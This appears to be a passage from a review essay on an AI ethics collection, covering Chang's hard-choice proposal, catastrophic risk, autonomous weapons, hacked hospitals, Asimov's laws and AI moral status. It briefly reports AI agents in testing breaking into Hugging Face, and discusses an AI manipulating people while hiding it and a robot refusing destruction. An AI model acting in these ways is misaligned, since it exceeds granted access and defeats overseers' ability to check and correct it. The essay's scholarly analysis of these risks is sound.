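| 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 | Law is worse |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.5, after a small rise in law's pay score to 8.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | Law is better |

Totals are numbers, so one must be higher than, lower than or equal to the other. If they are equal, even the smallest pay rise breaks the tie. Real choices between careers often don't work like this. Someone who has agonised over law and design for months will probably go on agonising after hearing that the law firm has added £500 to the salary. If the careers had been exactly equal, the £500 should have settled the matter. So they were not equal, and by assumption neither was better.

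Chang doubts that the choice is hard just because the person doesn't know enough about the two careers, or about what they want from life. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Chang's argument with an example about puddings. You taste an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and all that matters is which tastes better to you. You can't say that either does. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but you still couldn't say that the pie with cream tasted better than the sorbet. You are the authority on how things taste to you, so ignorance doesn't seem to explain the difficulty.

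Chang also distinguishes hard choices from cases in which the options can't be compared. If law and design were incomparable, there would be nothing to reason about, but people do reason about such choices and sometimes reach a justified decision. Hard choices also differ from cases of indeterminacy. It may be vague whether an odd-looking vehicle counts as a bus, and anyone who needs an answer can stipulate where the line falls. But a court can't decide whether to take a child into foster care by arbitrarily picking a more precise meaning of "the child's best interests".

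According to Chang, tossing a coin is always permissible in cases of uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, so far as the options themselves are concerned, but never in a hard choice. This is the least convincing part of the account. A doctor who is unsure which of two drugs works should look at the evidence before tossing a coin. And a coin seems fine for a hard choice between puddings, or between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025), which uses the holiday example, accepts that some choices are hard in roughly Chang's way but denies that tossing a coin is always wrong in them. The prohibition is much more plausible for decisions about foster care or prison sentences, which are the cases that matter for Chang's proposal.

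### Asking a person to commit

The copy of Chang's essay in Oxford's research archive ends after two pages, following the point about coins, so the details of the proposal given here come from later sources. These are mainly Chang (2025), a workshop draft in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, and *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. The published essay had the same core proposal, since Wang quotes its claim that in a hard choice a machine should "halt its processing and await human input".

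Chang would give the machine a fourth output. Besides choosing one option, choosing the other or declaring a tie, it could report that the choice is hard and leave it to a person. In the draft's main example, a factory uses a program to rank job applicants. Arun is very productive but a poor team player, while Bing is less productive but creative and good with colleagues. The program reports that they are on a par, and the hiring committee meets to discuss them.

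The committee can then either commit or drift. If it commits, it puts itself behind something that one candidate offers, such as productivity. Chang thinks this creates a new reason, so that Arun really does become the better hire for this firm. The program then increases the weight on productivity by the smallest amount that puts Arun ahead, and uses the new weight for later applicants. If the committee drifts, it chooses Arun for good reasons but without taking a stand on productivity. The program records that Arun got the job and leaves its weights alone. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, a summary of a talk Chang gave in 2025, Cheng reports a romantic example of the same distinction: you can commit to a life with Harry or just drift into a relationship with him.

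Chang argues that the committee would still need to meet even if a machine could learn to predict what it would commit to, because a prediction is not a commitment. If the value comes from people putting themselves behind something, then a program that changes its weights based on a forecast, even a perfect one, is acting on values that nobody yet has. In the Cherwell interview she compares this to letting your parents run your life. They may choose a good career for you, perhaps one on a par with the career you would have chosen, but you would still have given up something by not choosing it yourself.

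Readers who don't believe that commitment creates value will find this less persuasive, but they may still care who does the choosing. Chang writes in a footnote to her draft that it is important for people to be in charge of their own values, even if they sometimes get things wrong. This is close to the third defence of democracy, that people should be able to see their world as their own making. Lechterman isn't sure how much that is worth. Chang's proposal requires it to be worth a good deal, because she accepts that her machines would be slower and could never be fully autonomous in fields such as hiring and sentencing. She thinks this is as it should be, since a field full of hard choices isn't well suited to AI.

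Goodman uses the same theory to argue that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. Chang presents her redesign as a different lesson from Goodman's, but the two are similar in practice because both leave hard choices to people. Chang adds that the machine should be able to detect when it has reached one.

### When there is no time to ask

That last ability may be the easier part to build. Wang sketches a system that contains several scoring models with slightly different weights and reports a hard choice whenever they rank the options differently. With the careers above, a model that gives pay a weight of 0.6 scores law higher and one that gives it 0.4 scores design higher, so the system would report a hard choice. It would still do so after the small pay rise, as it should for a hard choice. Setting the range of weights is difficult, because a wide range would refer nearly every choice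 to a person and a narrow one almost none. Whoever sets the range therefore largely decides which choices count as hard.

Wang mainly objects to the machine handing hard choices to a person. A self-driving car may meet many hard choices on a single journey, such as how to divide a small risk between its passenger and a cyclist. Handing each of them to the passenger would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and probably cause crashes. Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading, healthcare and military uses. Chang concedes that her design would be too inefficient for some applications, but a car that waits for instructions at seventy miles an hour would also be dangerous.

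Wang also asks why machines need to recognise hard choices, when people have long let older computer programs make decisions without doing so. Wang answers partly that AI systems do more kinds of work with less supervision, so this limitation matters more. Wang further complains that Chang doesn't say which kind of AI she means. A chatbot will readily say that a choice between careers is hard and explain why. Wang doesn't count this as recognising a hard choice, because the chatbot is predicting what a person would say and has no stake in the options. That distinction may not matter much for Chang's purposes, provided the chatbot reliably passes the right cases to a person.

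Chang sees two alternatives when nobody can be asked in time. The machine can pick at random, which is quick and sometimes fair but seems wrong when a lot is at stake. Or it can resolve the choice as people do, by changing its own priorities. Chang says that no current system can do this the way people can, and that one that could might adopt priorities its owners would hate. Chang leaves open whether anyone should build such a system.

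Another solution seems to be for people to commit in advance, as one of Wang's own examples suggests. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients a better chance of getting one, but the organs spend longer in transit. The researchers identified the rules that were worse in every respect and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once the policymakers have chosen, an algorithm can rank the patients for each liver without further human input. Goodman similarly suggests that people commit to one definition of fairness, which the AI system would then apply.

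Engineers already decide how a self-driving car weighs safety against comfort and progress. As Wang notes, they choose the weights that make the car drive reliably, and nobody claims the weights are ethically right. A public decision about those weights would be closer to what Chang wants than having the car stop to consult its passenger. It wouldn't cover hard choices that nobody foresaw, but it would deal with many of those that recur on the road.

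## How the book treats catastrophic risk and digital minds

Chang and Lechterman each mention briefly that an advanced AI might turn against people, but neither develops the point. No title in the book mentions human extinction or a loss of control over AI. The publisher says that no issue is more important now than AI, but its list of the book's topics, which includes identity, insurance, policing and defence, leaves out both dangers. The authors almost certainly knew about the subject. In May 2023, more than a year before the book came out, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

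### Two remarks about catastrophe

Chang makes this remark while explaining why some technologists want to forbid machines to make decisions for people. One reason is bias. Another may be a "surprisingly resilient" fear that current technology is a stepping stone to an AGI that could obliterate humanity. She mentions this fear only to explain the ban, which she rejects, and doesn't discuss whether the fear is justified. Her wording suggests that she expected it to have faded by now.

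Chang's practical reasons for rejecting the ban are less convincing to someone who has this fear. If the danger is extinction, even an imperfect ban might be worth having, and it could cover only the most capable systems and leave mortgage software alone. Chang calls alignment "arguably the most important open problem in AI", but her own contribution to it is about machines that mishandle hard choices, which is a different problem from machines that escape human control.

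Lechterman remarks that a "survival instinct" might lead an AI ruler to manipulate people. He treats this as another obstacle to algocracy that might be overcome, which is fair, since a thought experiment can assume that the AI is safe.

The assumption matters much more if anyone treats algocracy as a plan. People can check whether a biased system has improved by comparing its decisions about different groups, but it is harder to check whether an AI has stopped manipulating people, because a manipulative AI would try to hide it. A country that wrongly concluded the manipulation had stopped might also be unable to take power back. So even someone who cares only about results could reasonably favor keeping democracy long after the problem seemed solved.

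Gill reports that several contributors compare AI with earlier technologies. His examples include printing, mechanical transport and nuclear fission, which heats homes but also destroyed Hiroshima. He doesn't say which examples come from the essays. He adds that nobody in the book argues that AI can be reversed.

*AI in Medicine* (2021), a chapter in Edmonds's earlier collection *Future Morality*, has a similar emphasis. It mentions superintelligent machines taking over only as a contrast to the risks it takes more seriously, such as biased algorithms that nobody can challenge and sick people with no doctor or nurse to hold their hand.

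### Autonomous weapons

Eggert, who writes about autonomous weapons in the book, is wary of discussing them in terms of catastrophe. In her 2023 article *Autonomised harming*, she says that people have "hyped up" these weapons as apocalyptic killer robots. Her subject is any case in which an algorithm decides whether to harm someone, and whom. That includes a self-driving car that has to choose between two pedestrians, but not a drone steered from another continent, because the pilot still decides.

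Moral rules about killing rely on rights and duties. An attacker may lose his right not to be killed, for example, and a soldier has a duty to spare bystanders. Eggert points out that AI systems have neither rights nor duties, so it is unclear how these rules apply when one decides to kill. This would be a problem even for a weapon that never malfunctioned.

She thinks the hardest problems arise when reducing harm conflicts with putting wrongs right afterwards. In an invented example, soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in an operation, while autonomous weapons would wrongly kill six. But a soldier who kills wrongly can apologise, pay compensation or go to prison, and when a weapon does the killing, there may be nobody who owes the families any of this. A government could partly solve this problem by accepting liability in advance for whatever its weapons do. The families would then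 get compensation, though they still couldn't see a killer held to account.

The chapter's title in *AI Morality* links these weapons to human rights. Eggert (2022) had already argued in *Handle With Care*, a discussion paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, that the laws of war are not enough. Those laws allow an army to cause some civilian deaths as a side effect, provided they are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Human rights belong to each person separately, so someone who starts from them will want to know what the army could say to each of the six, and "it would otherwise have been ten" may not be an adequate answer.

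### Hacked hospitals

According to the abstract of his chapter, *Cyber-risks and medical ethics*, Kiener (2024) argues that medical AI is open to new types of attack as well as familiar ones, and that medical practice will inevitably have to change. In *'You may be hacked' and other things doctors should tell you*, Kiener (2020) argues for one such change, warning patients, and his argument there probably overlaps with the chapter's.

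Patients have to give informed consent, so doctors must tell them about possible harms. In some American cases, judges have limited this duty to any "inherent" risk, one that "exists in and is inseparable from the procedure itself". A cyber-attack looks like a crime that happens to take place in a hospital. Doctors lack the expertise to predict who will attack their patients, so on this view they need not mention the risk of one.

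Kiener replies that doctors already have to disclose the risks of their equipment, and that computers are becoming unavoidable in medicine. He also points to "input attacks", in which an attacker changes a few pixels in an MRI scan, too slightly for anyone to see, and an AI system that would have classified the tissue as benign classifies it as malignant with over 99% confidence. The attacker hasn't altered the AI system, and the doctor has done nothing wrong. Kiener concludes that the risk is inherent after all, because no procedure that relies on such a system can avoid this weakness.

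This is persuasive about the weakness but less so about the attack, because a criminal would still need access to the stored scans, and a hospital can make that harder to get. The weakness alone may be enough for Kiener's purpose, since doctors can know about it without predicting any crime. But patients may not benefit from hearing about it, because they can't do much about a risk whose size nobody knows except refuse the procedure. Kiener proposes disclosure at least for certain high-stakes procedures, which seems a sensible limit.

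The NZ Herald's reviewer opens with two stories of this kind without saying which essay they come from, if any. In one, Dick Cheney's staff disabled the wireless function of his implanted defibrillator in case an assassin used it to kill him. The reviewer dates Cheney's heart transplant to 2007, but his staff disabled the wireless function that year, and he had the transplant in 2012. The story would suit Kiener's chapter, though nothing else connects it to him.

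The other story is probably Kiener's, since he began his 2020 article with it. In September 2020 hackers disabled the computers of a hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman in a critical condition died after staff had to send her elsewhere. Kiener called this the first reported death after a cyber-attack, and the NZ Herald's reviewer says that the hackers killed her. But *Wired* reported later in November 2020 that German prosecutors had concluded that the delay made no difference and that she died of her medical condition alone. The case still shows that an attack can close an emergency department, but it is a poor example of a killing by hackers. The reviewer also cites a 2022 survey by the security firm Sophos in which 66% of health organisations, across 31 countries, had suffered ransomware attacks.

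In these examples people attack computers, some of which run AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR described in an August 2026 investigation. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but it makes the omission of loss of control over AI look stranger than it did in 2024.

### A different balance in Liao's collection

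In 2020, Oxford University Press published a collection with a different balance, S. Matthew Liao's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Symons (2025), in *Review Essay*, describes it as seventeen essays in four sections, which cover how to make machines act ethically, the issues AI raises in the near term, what superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could mean in the long run, and whether AI could be conscious or have moral status. Judging by the titles, two of the twenty essays in Edmonds's book are about digital minds and none is devoted to superintelligence.

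Liao's book runs to more than 450 pages and has contributions from AI scientists as well as academic philosophers, while Edmonds's is a much shorter introduction. It makes sense to start general readers with harms they may already have met, such as a biased algorithm or a hacked hospital. But they also read about extinction in the newspapers, and an introductory book is a good place to learn whether that fear is reasonable.

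Essays on long-term questions don't necessarily become dated faster than essays on topical ones. More than four years after Liao's collection appeared, Symons judged that its discussions of superintelligence and the moral status of AI were still valuable.

### Millican on intelligence and sentience

Millican's "Artificial General Intelligence: Shocks, Sentience, and Moral Status" is the essay closest to these subjects. Gill gives it one sentence in his review, reporting that Millican insists machine "intelligence", with its huge capacity to process information, should not be confused with the sentient and often intuitive intelligence that humans also have. This fits Millican's earlier argument in *Alan Turing and Human-Like Intelligence* (2021) that intelligence should be understood as sophisticated information processing for some purpose, separate from the conscious experience that goes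 with it in humans.

If intelligence and sentience are separate, a machine's ability to pass a bar exam is no evidence that it can suffer. Anyone who thinks moral status requires sentience should then not treat a machine's intelligence as evidence of moral status. Showing that a machine could never be sentient would take a further premise, such as that only living things can have feelings.

The distinction also matters for catastrophic risk, because an AI system could pursue a harmful goal very effectively without experiencing anything. Even if machines aren't sentient, that is no reason to think they are safe.

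### A robot that must obey

Palacios-González's "Robotic Persons and Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics" is older than its 2024 publication suggests. Lawrence, Palacios-González and Harris (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cited an unpublished manuscript with the same title. Reviewers have not reported what he concludes, but the problem of applying these laws to a person follows from the laws themselves. Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer, gave his robots three of them:

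1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Suppose someone orders a robot to walk into a furnace. No human gets hurt, so the First Law gives it no ground to refuse, and the Second requires it to obey. It may protect itself only when doing so doesn't conflict with an order, so it must walk in. Any human can give such an order, even without a good reason. If walking into the fire were the only way to save somebody from a burnt hand, the robot would have to do it even without an order. Because the First Law protects only humans, anyone can also order one robot to destroy another. Asimov himself saw the difficulty in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), where two strangers set out to take a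 robot apart for fun and the laws leave it unable to resist.

None of this matters if the robot is like a washing machine. But John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can reason, reflect and recognise itself as the same self over time, which doesn't require flesh. If a robot met this definition, the three laws would let anyone have a person killed on a whim. Blum's *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition* compares them to the slave laws of Britain's American colonies, which sustained slavery by keeping slaves in their place.

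Governments have nonetheless taken Asimov's laws seriously. Hedlund and Persson report that in 2007 South Korea planned a robot ethics charter that would reflect them, though the 2018 revision doesn't mention them. In 2016 the European Parliament suggested both recognising robots as "electronic persons" and using the laws for guidance. It meant a legal status for handling liability, a little like a company's. But the two suggestions would be a terrible combination if applied to persons in Locke's sense.

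One repair would be to replace "human being" with "person" in the First Law. The robot could then refuse to walk into the furnace, since obeying would injure a person. But if it became dangerous, it might also refuse to let people destroy it. Switching it off temporarily may be easier to justify than destroying it if it wakes with its memories intact, because that is closer to an anaesthetic than to death.

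Another option would be to build robots that want to obey. Petersen notes that some authors think robots could never be wronged, while others think that making robots of human-like moral significance do menial work would be a new form of slavery. He thinks people could permissibly create robots that have moral significance and enjoy serving. A robot that likes doing laundry gets what it wants by doing it, so it is hard to say who has wronged it.

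Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, a chapter in Liao's collection, find this much more troubling. They begin from the principle that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. They argue that some possible AI would not differ from humans in any relevant way, and so would deserve similar consideration. They particularly worry that people will build such an AI to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its makers. They object even if it is cheerful, because they think a being whose life matters as much as a human's should be able to recognise that it does. They want designers to give such an AI self-respect and the freedom to explore values beyond those its makers chose.

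An AI free to revise its values could be harder to control, because it might revise the ones that kept people safe. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that AI development has to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration, and that doing both would be very hard. Asimov's laws address the danger to humans by giving up on fair treatment of the AI. Schwitzgebel and Garza's proposal protects the AI but could leave people less safe. Much of this is still speculative. Bradley and Saad's discussion, for example, includes detailed computer emulations of human brains, which may be decades away.

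Palacios-González has also considered the danger to humans. Eight years before the book came out, he and his co-authors in *Artificial Intelligence* questioned the assumption that AI persons would respect humans in return for being respected. They suggested that AI persons might be so different in nature from humans that the two could not live peacefully in the same place. They treated this conflict as a problem about persons rather than malfunctioning tools.

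### Disagreement about AI consciousness

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious, or will be agents in a demanding sense, in the near future, and that either might be enough for moral status. They asked companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. Their argument about agency is a problem for anyone who relies only on the distinction between intelligence and sentience. If setting goals and reasoning about them could give a being moral status, then some of the abilities that machines are gaining would matter to whether they have it.

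Philosophers disagree about how likely conscious AI is. *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict* cites a survey in which 39% of philosophers thought that future AI systems could be conscious and 27% found it implausible. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel expects that companies will soon build systems that are conscious according to some leading theories but not others, before research can show which theories are right.

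Wrongly granting or wrongly denying moral status to AI could do great harm. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a 2026 review of three books on moral status, considers what would follow if near-future AI could consciously deliberate at least as well as humans. Many ethical theories give great weight to that ability, so if such systems were very numerous and their interests conflicted with ours, they could have strong claims against us. If the systems felt nothing, sacrifices made for their sake would benefit no one. Schwitzgebel and Garza would rather avoid the dilemma by not building systems whose moral status is in serious doubt. That is prudent, but companies racing to build more capable systems are unlikely to follow the advice.

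Shevlin, in *Consciousness, Machines, and Moral Status*, thinks that if anything settles the debate, it will probably be changes in public attitudes as people form closer relationships with AI. Those relationships depend largely on how well a system talks and seems to understand its user. If Shevlin is right, people may grant machines moral status for being intelligent, which is the confusion Millican warns against.
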